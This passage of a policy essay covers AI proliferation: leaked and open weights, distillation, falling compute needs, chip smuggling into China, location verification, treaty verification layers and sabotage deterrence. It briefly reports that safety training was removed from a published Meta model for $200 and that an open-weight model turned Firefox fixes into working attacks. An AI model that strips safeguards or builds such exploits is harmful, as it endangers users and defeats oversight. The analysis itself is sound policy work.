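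A developer who deletes a model can't prove that no copy survives, because ordinary training creates many copies on many different chips. By contrast, once inspectors had watched Iraq's highly enriched uranium leave the country, Iraq no longer had it. In this respect a trained model is more like a microbe than like plutonium, since someone can take a copy while the owner still has the original.

Control through chips therefore has to work before or during training. After that, control depends on keeping the weights secure from hackers, employees and perhaps governments, and a single leak can be permanent. Suppose five companies have models of similar ability, and each has a 95% chance of protecting its weights for a year. The chance that none leaks is 77% after one year (0.95⁵) and 60% after two. Safety training doesn't help much once a copy is out, because it can be removed. In 2023, researchers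 removed it from one of Meta's published models for $200, using a single chip.

Many companies, most of them Chinese, deliberately publish their models' weights. Researchers and businesses get a model that nobody can take away or monitor, but nobody can take it away from criminals either. The lag between the best closed models and these "open-weight" models is therefore a fair measure of how long a dangerous ability stays limited to a few organizations.

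Epoch AI compared open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?* separated tests with public questions from those with private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists more results, including one for models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card.

| What researchers compared | Published | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
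| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Tests with public questions | Undated | 4–6 months |
| Tests with private questions | Undated | 8–10 months |
| Hacking skills (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Hacking skills (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Models on consumer hardware | August 2025 | A year or less |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that some developers prepare their models for the public tests, so the true gap is probably nearer the top of these ranges. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from 6–10 months in 2025, but it doesn't treat this as a forecast, because no open-weight model had yet matched the jump of April 2026. CAISI, the American government's testing center, judged that the summer's best open-weight model for hacking was still well below the strongest closed American models. The gap can close faster than the averages suggest. According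 to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was 6–12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that rivaled the best American ones on some important tests, though not necessarily tests of hacking.

### Learning from a rival's answers

The lag is so short partly because of distillation, in which a developer asks a strong model a great many questions and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. The weaker model gets much of the benefit of the stronger model's training without anyone stealing the stronger model's weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude.

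Distillation can save a lot of compute when the skill is narrow. A smaller model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, against 79.8% for R1 itself. A much smaller distilled model scored only 28.9%, so shrinking a model too far loses much of the skill. Epoch AI guesses that, across a broad range of abilities, distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably less than ten.

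Imitating leading models helps followers catch up but does little to help them overtake. If the leading developers agreed not to train a more capable model, or trained one but kept it private, followers would have nothing new to distill. Limits on the few largest training runs would therefore slow smaller developers too, including those that inspectors couldn't find.

Gomes warns that restricting open weights also has drawbacks. Most countries don't have the chips to train a large model, so downloading one is their main way to get AI that they control. If richer countries cut off that access, these countries may turn to smugglers or to suppliers with fewer safeguards. Eisenhower responded to a similar problem by sharing reactors in return for promises. The equivalent for AI would be cheap access to models that run in supervised data centers, but the countries using those models would not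 control them.

### Falling compute needs

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. If the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year, then in four years a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Nobody knows how fast algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed halves every six to eight months, which is a reduction of roughly three- to fourfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the rate is between two- and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests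 a still higher rate, based on the model that used the least compute to reach each level of ability. That measure is relevant to proliferation because it includes followers who learned from the leaders, but it rests on few models.

The table shows what some of these rates would mean for a 100-day training run on H100 chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed after four years | Chips needed |
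|---|---|---|
| No fall | 10²⁶ | 39,000 |
| Twofold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2,400 |
| Threefold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 480 |
| Tenfold | 10²² | 4 |

With a fiftyfold yearly saving, one chip could do the job in 15 hours, which is hard to believe. Even a tenfold yearly saving looks doubtful over a long period. After six years it would reach a millionfold, which Epoch AI's estimate describes as hard to reconcile with how little the basic design of models has changed. Companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so researchers have to fit trends to a few guesses.

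The training compute needed to reach a given level of capability does fall over time, though. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 the following January with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative, and Moonshot may have saved some compute through distillation.

Part of the measured progress may also be out of reach for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computing power as training runs get bigger. The larger was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the study's experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older design in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. If that pattern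 holds, a developer with a few hundred chips saves less computing power than the measured rates imply. The evidence is thin, because the study extends results from tiny models to ones about 100,000 times larger. Better training data, which probably explains much of the recent progress, may help small developers as much as large ones.

The amount of fissile material needed for a weapon shows no such trend. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities since the 1970s. Cochran wants them cut to an eighth, but that would be a single correction. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, it drops to an eighth in under two years and keeps falling.

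Inspection gets harder at the same pace as training gets more efficient. Suppose a country has declared a million chips, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the removal of enough chips for the training run. By the formula the IAEA uses for cans of plutonium, they need to check only 60 chips if the run takes 39,000. If the number of chips the run takes falls threefold each year, they need to check about 4,800 after four years. If the run took only four chips, they would have to check about 438,000.

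A fixed legal limit would also weaken. After four years of threefold annual improvement, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁶ operations could train a model that would take 8 × 10²⁷ operations today. Regulators could lower the limit each year, but they would then have to watch more and more developers, including many with harmless projects. Barnett therefore thinks that governments serious about restraint would have to restrict some AI research as well. Nuclear controls have mostly not needed to restrict research.

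Meanwhile, the compute used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a company that can afford the newest chips should stay well ahead of one with a few hundred chips. Controlling compute is therefore much better at limiting who has the best model than at keeping any particular ability rare.

### From training to use

Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies already used most AI computing to run models rather than to train them. Since then, developers have made models more capable by running them for longer on each problem. A rule based only on training will not account for all of that ability.

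The change also makes chips matter more after a model's weights leak. A thief with eight chips might run one or a few copies of the stolen model, but couldn't run thousands of copies day and night on a research project. Chip controls can still limit harms that require a lot of computing, even if the weights are public.

Many harmful uses of AI don't require many chips. AISI had several models attack a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the open-weight models finished the task, but a long attempt cost about $46 with one and $1.19 with another. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that an open-weight model had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. No plausible limit on chips would stop someone from spending that much on computing.

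### What a short delay can achieve

Delay helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because some governments lost interest in the bomb before they had built it. A year or two is seldom long enough for that, and AI companies with paying customers are less likely to lose interest than generals were. A short delay in the spread of AI is therefore useful only if it gives defenders time to prepare.

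Some of that preparation is already scheduled. Suppose that in December 2026 one company has a model that could break older encryption or help a novice order dangerous DNA, and that others match it six months later, in June 2027. By then Anthropic and OpenAI should have nearly finished moving to new encryption standards, but the American rules on DNA screening won't take full effect until October 2027, and the European ones may not have passed. With a two-year lag, all of these could be in place, and slower companies would have had time to replace their encryption too. Maintainers of open-source software could also work through more of their backlog if someone funded the help.

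But two years is too short to develop and deploy some of the tools that would make compute easier to control. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or five and a half to eight years in all. If governments want such meters, they have to start while the supply chain is still concentrated, before they know whether they will need them. Barnett also argues for acting early, because nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first that should never have been trained.

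## Tracking chips and verifying limits on AI

Many AI chips are already untracked. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The piece is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who has studied ways to locate such chips.

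The interview doesn't name the source of the figure, but it is probably Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% range of 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but counts in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines this unit as a chip's top speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's median is higher in that unit, at 660,000 with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, because many smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100. This would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's.

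### How to count smuggled chips

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and combined the results. The first starts where chips leave the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, were diverted. Epoch AI lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling.

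The estimate depends most on the allowance for undetected smuggling. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China and investigators detected 80% of the trade, the true total would be about 190,000. At a detection rate of 10%, it would be 1.5 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible, with a median of 25%, and this half of the model gives totals from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling.

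The second method starts with the dealers in China. Epoch AI assumes that between 38 and 150 dealers were active in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own purchases. This gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both ranges are so wide that they were likely to overlap.

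The dealer model builds on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

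All these figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers, a practice that was generally legal when Epoch AI published its estimate in April.

### Prosecutions and new rules

Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total in H100-equivalents. In the larger, American prosecutors charged several employees of Supermicro, a company that builds servers, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware through a front company. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. The other case relies on press reports about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. An IAEA inspector would call the other 50,000 unaccounted for rather than smuggled, and Epoch AI allows that none of them may have gone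 to China.

Most of the other cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. One broker's $120 million order for 2,400 chips was so big that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation, but Epoch AI still includes it among its smuggling cases.

Chips are easy to divert because they often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and because selling restricted chips inside China isn't a crime. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the non-profit C4ADS, traces likely routes through Chinese universities and Southeast Asia. An expert quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips go after the first export. In August 2025, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments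 Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* relayed a Reuters report that US officials had hidden trackers in some suspicious shipments.

The policy has also changed direction several times. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and the *Financial Times* reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of AI chips in the next three months. The government lifted the restriction in July. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire notes that the government announced plans that December to approve sales of the H200, the most powerful AI chip it had ever allowed China to buy. The four years of smuggling took place under shifting, lightly enforced rules, so a stricter system might do better.

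The Commerce Department tried to tighten controls on AI chip exports on November 16, 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that took effect without the usual public comment. Companies now need a license to sell advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The rule also covers renting the chips. Exporters and foreign data centers must check whether anyone in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, owns or controls their customers.

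Two weeks later, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for confirming the identity and location of chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. That is less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate of the number of chips smuggled. Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement will start or what will happen to companies that refuse.

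### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Congressional leaders want to attach it and two related bills to the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed for more than 50 years in a row. One of the related bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. The other, the MATCH Act, would restrict chipmaking machines.

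Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures for the first time on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged the smuggling at a Senate hearing the same day. By December 5 the bills were in the package but were not yet law.

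Even if the bills pass, tracking would not start immediately. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gives the Commerce Department a year to require the first checks, while the original bill gave it 180 days. Stronger checks might not be required for about four years. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits, although inspections work best when owners can't predict them. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the objection is consistent with nuclear practice, since IAEA inspectors visit some fuel factories on random dates.

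### How to locate a chip

The simplest check is to send an inspector to the data center to read the chips' serial numbers and compare them with the sales records. This works well, but it takes time and travel, and it confirms only that the chips were there that day.

The main alternative uses the speed of light to limit how far away a chip can be. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a key that only it holds, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply after five milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 1,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. Even at the speed of light in empty space, the limit would be 750 kilometers, which still rules out China. A slow reply is less informative, because ordinary network traffic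 causes delays. Replies to several servers narrow down the area.

This method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News. A timing error of a third of a millisecond shifts the estimate that far. That is accurate enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring data centers it is in, and the method can't show who is using the chip. A well-funded opponent might also be able to make a chip seem to be somewhere it isn't.

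Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared these two methods with several others, including video inspections, inventory software and satellite positioning. They judged only physical inspections and signal timing to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions about costs and smuggling. Signal timing found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections in every scenario.

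Such a consistent result is strong evidence about which method is better value, but it doesn't show how many smuggled chips either method would find. Feldgoise says nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. When a chip stops replying, investigators have a lead, but someone still has to go and find out what happened to it. CSET therefore wants inspections as a supplement. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained, so the bureau may struggle to follow up the leads.

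### Industry's objections and the replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also found that using signal timing to verify location seems feasible and fairly cheap to add through software alone. Nvidia's decision to require its own tracking tool makes the claim of infeasibility harder to defend. However, that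 tool relies on chips' signed reports about themselves, which Nvidia supports only on its newest models.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and a good reason to check customers as well, as the November rule requires. But location is still useful, because many of the alleged schemes physically moved chips to China.

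Nvidia has also worried about trust. In August 2025, days after a Chinese regulator summoned it over supposed security risks in the H20, it published a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." Foreign buyers may prefer a Chinese chip to one that reports to the US government. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for the bill, replies that signal timing protects privacy and would let the United States approve more exports, since officials would no longer have to choose between broad bans and large-scale smuggling. The privacy argument is fairly convincing, because a reply time reveals nothing about what the chip is doing, but foreign governments may not believe it.

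Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that chips were never a permanent chokepoint and that people will get around any single point of control. Export controls do raise costs, though, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price.

### A significant quantity of chips

Regulators could try to define a significant quantity for chips like the one for fissile material, such as the number needed to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. Suppose each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, and runs at 40% of that. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so:

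Chips needed = 10²⁶ / (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) ≈ 29,000

The earlier figure of 39,000 chips for the same run assumed 30% utilization. At $25,000 each, roughly the maker's price implied by two of Epoch AI's cases, 29,000 chips would cost about $725 million. Buying them from smugglers would cost $1.1 billion to $1.45 billion.

| Smuggled or missing chips | H100-equivalents | Significant quantities of 29,000 |
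|---|---|---|
| Hao Global plea deal | 1,776 | 0.06 |
| Megaspeed, if all the missing chips went to China | 111,000 | 4 |
| Supermicro, as alleged | 141,000 | 5 |
| Epoch AI's range for 2024–25 | 290,000–1.6 million | 10–55 |
| Epoch AI's median | 660,000 | 23 |

The largest known seizures of stolen HEU were about a tenth of a nuclear significant quantity. By this measure, a single chip case may have involved about 50 times as much. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the smuggled chips went to many buyers and a large training run needs its chips connected to each other. One dealer described orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time, too few to train a leading model. But the gap is too large to be explained entirely by how the chips were dispersed.

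The figure of 29,000 would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one Nvidia B200 chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so 12,000 B200s would be enough. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, so does the number of chips. A developer willing to wait 300 days instead of 100 needs only a third as many. Together, these three changes would reduce the number to about 1,300 B200s.

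Whether regulators should lower the limit depends on its purpose. If they want to keep one dangerous ability rare, they would have to lower it every year. If they only want to supervise the few companies with the most capable models, they could raise it, since those companies' training runs keep growing. Either way, they should set the limit in operations per second rather than number of chips, which would at least account for faster hardware.

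They would need a timeliness goal as well. An inspector who came once a year would leave time for three 100-day runs between visits.

### What rivals would have to check

Export controls let one country check what happens to chips it has sold. An agreement between the United States and China would have to let each country check the other's chips, including those made domestically, without exposing secrets that either would refuse to share. Suppose they agreed that nobody would train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations until it had passed certain safety tests. Inspectors would need to know where large groups of chips were and what those chips were doing.

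Mauricio Baker concluded in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear powers have managed. The technical preparation involves developing a secure and affordable way for inspectors inside a data center to confirm that the hardware complies with the rules without seeing confidential work. The political preparation involves starting an incomplete inspection system early, with powers and precedents that let governments close its gaps once they want to.

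Nuclear history offers an example of each. Under New START, inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their shape. When inspectors found Iraq's secret program in 1991, the IAEA already had staff, laboratories and agreements with most countries, so governments could expand its powers instead of creating an agency during a crisis. But Baker's conclusion depends on the preparation, most of which remains undone three years later.

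Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes how the technical part might work. Every so often, each chip would store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The owner would keep a full record of the training run, and inspectors would check fingerprints from a random sample of chips against that record. They could also repeat randomly chosen pieces of the run on a computer that both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched.

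Checking the record needn't take much computing. Suppose it has 10,000 pieces and the owner has falsified 5% of them. Repeating 60 pieces chosen at random gives a 95% chance of including at least one false piece (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) and redoes only 0.6% of the work.

Work that the owner leaves out of the record entirely is harder to find. Inspectors could draw up a balance, as they do for plutonium, by comparing the computing a country's chips could have done with the computing it declared. If the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's total, China had about two million at the end of 2025, and 29,000 is about 1.5% of that. With the same alarm settings as in the reprocessing example, inspectors would have to measure the use of all those chips with a standard deviation of about 0.4%. That looks unrealistic, because chips sit idle, break down and run at varying speeds. The United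 States has several times as many chips, so a balance there would have to be even more accurate. Inspectors would therefore need a way to monitor individual machines, as they do at a reprocessing plant.

### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) covers rules for AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification that states could eventually use: one inside the chips, two using separate devices attached to the chips, and three relying on people. The table groups the last three together.

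| Layer | What it observes | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Which programs and models it runs | Signed reports from the newest chips | Security that holds when a state owns the chip |
| Devices on network cables | Data moving between chips | Ordinary monitoring equipment | Versions that both sides trust |
| Physical sensors | Power use and similar signals | Meters | Proof that they can tell permitted work from forbidden work |
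| People, such as whistleblowers and staff whom inspectors interview | Undeclared projects and sites | Interviews, intelligence services, some legal protection | Safety for staff who speak up in both countries |

Several layers are most useful when they work independently. If each of the six had only an even chance of catching a violation, independent of the others, a cheat would get past all six one time in 64 and past the three that rely on people one time in eight. The layers may be less independent than that, since a government determined to cheat would probably try to get around several at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't faced serious attempts to defeat it, and that such a system would need protection against abuse by whoever ran it.

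Governments could begin with the layers that rely on people, because those need no new hardware. These layers would probably work better in the United States, where employees of AI companies leak to the press and sometimes testify to Congress, than in China, where an employee who told foreign inspectors about a secret project would risk prison. Chinese officials might see that as an advantage, since they would learn more than they revealed, and American officials would want to wait for the devices for the same reason.

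None of the device-based layers helps with an undeclared data center. Inspectors would need a full list of chips, which is easiest to compile at the few factories that make them. The list would have to cover chips made in China as well as Taiwan. Chips already smuggled would leave a gap at the start, though China might declare them in return for amnesty. Rehman notes that the Chip Security Act would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every advanced chip exported, which could one day help verify a treaty.

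Simpler checks could be ready sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, which Avellar co-wrote, lists some that the United States could introduce in about a year. They are meant for enforcing export controls, but they would also give officials practice and perhaps set the sort of precedents that Baker thinks a treaty would need.

### Sabotage as a way to enforce limits

The obvious penalties for breaking an agreement are sanctions and a halt to chip sales. These would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips and thinks it is about to gain a decisive advantage.

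In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterring such a country with the threat of sabotage. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM). If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligent AI, its rivals would disable the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing its data centers. Since every state would expect this, none would try. They think states already roughly deter each other this way, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They also want states to track AI chips much as they track fissile material.

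The name recalls mutual assured destruction, which deters a nuclear attack through the threat of retaliation. A nuclear power can wait until it is attacked, but a government that relies on sabotage has to act before a project has hurt anyone, and has to judge correctly how close the project is to success.

Critics focus on that judgment. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued that states can't see each other's AI progress clearly enough and that sabotage might not stop a project for long. Jason Ross Arnold called the first difficulty an "observability problem" and warned that a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. If each of two rivals had a 5% chance every year of mistaking an ordinary project for a decisive one, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be 64%. Not every mistake would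 lead to an attack, but a single attack on a nuclear power's data centers could start a war.

Supporters can answer that AI companies are easy to spy on and that large data centers are hard to hide. That helps with finding the data centers, but not with knowing what runs in them, which even inspectors who get inside can't yet determine well.

The doubts about how long sabotage would work seem at least as serious. Destroying a data center with 29,000 H100s would eliminate about 1.5% of China's chips, by the estimate above, and copies of the model's weights could survive elsewhere. Bombing in Iran wrecked plants that take years to rebuild, but it also ended the inspections that had shown what Iran was doing. An AI project whose staff and weights survived an attack could continue in smaller, better hidden buildings, and its government might be more determined than before.

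Verification could make the threat of sabotage less dangerous by reducing mistakes. But a reliable list of data centers is also a list of targets, and both sides know it. Fear of revealing targets helped to defeat the Baruch Plan, and it now gives Iran a reason to keep inspectors out. "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes a kind of deterrence that needs each side's data centers to be vulnerable, so revealing their locations might not undermine it, but a general would probably object to handing them over.

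### Where talks between the United States and China stand

Presidents Trump and Xi met in September 2026 as Senate Democrats pressed Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents after the meeting.

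The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but didn't describe any, and China's account said AI should stay "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this.

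An incident channel is useful and needs no inspectors, but neither government has published a limit on training runs or chips that the other could check. The chip bills in Congress may also make an agreement harder to reach. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's anger in July at the plan to put them in the defense bill. If the bills pass, American negotiators will be asking China to let inspectors count its chips while American law stops China from buying the best ones.
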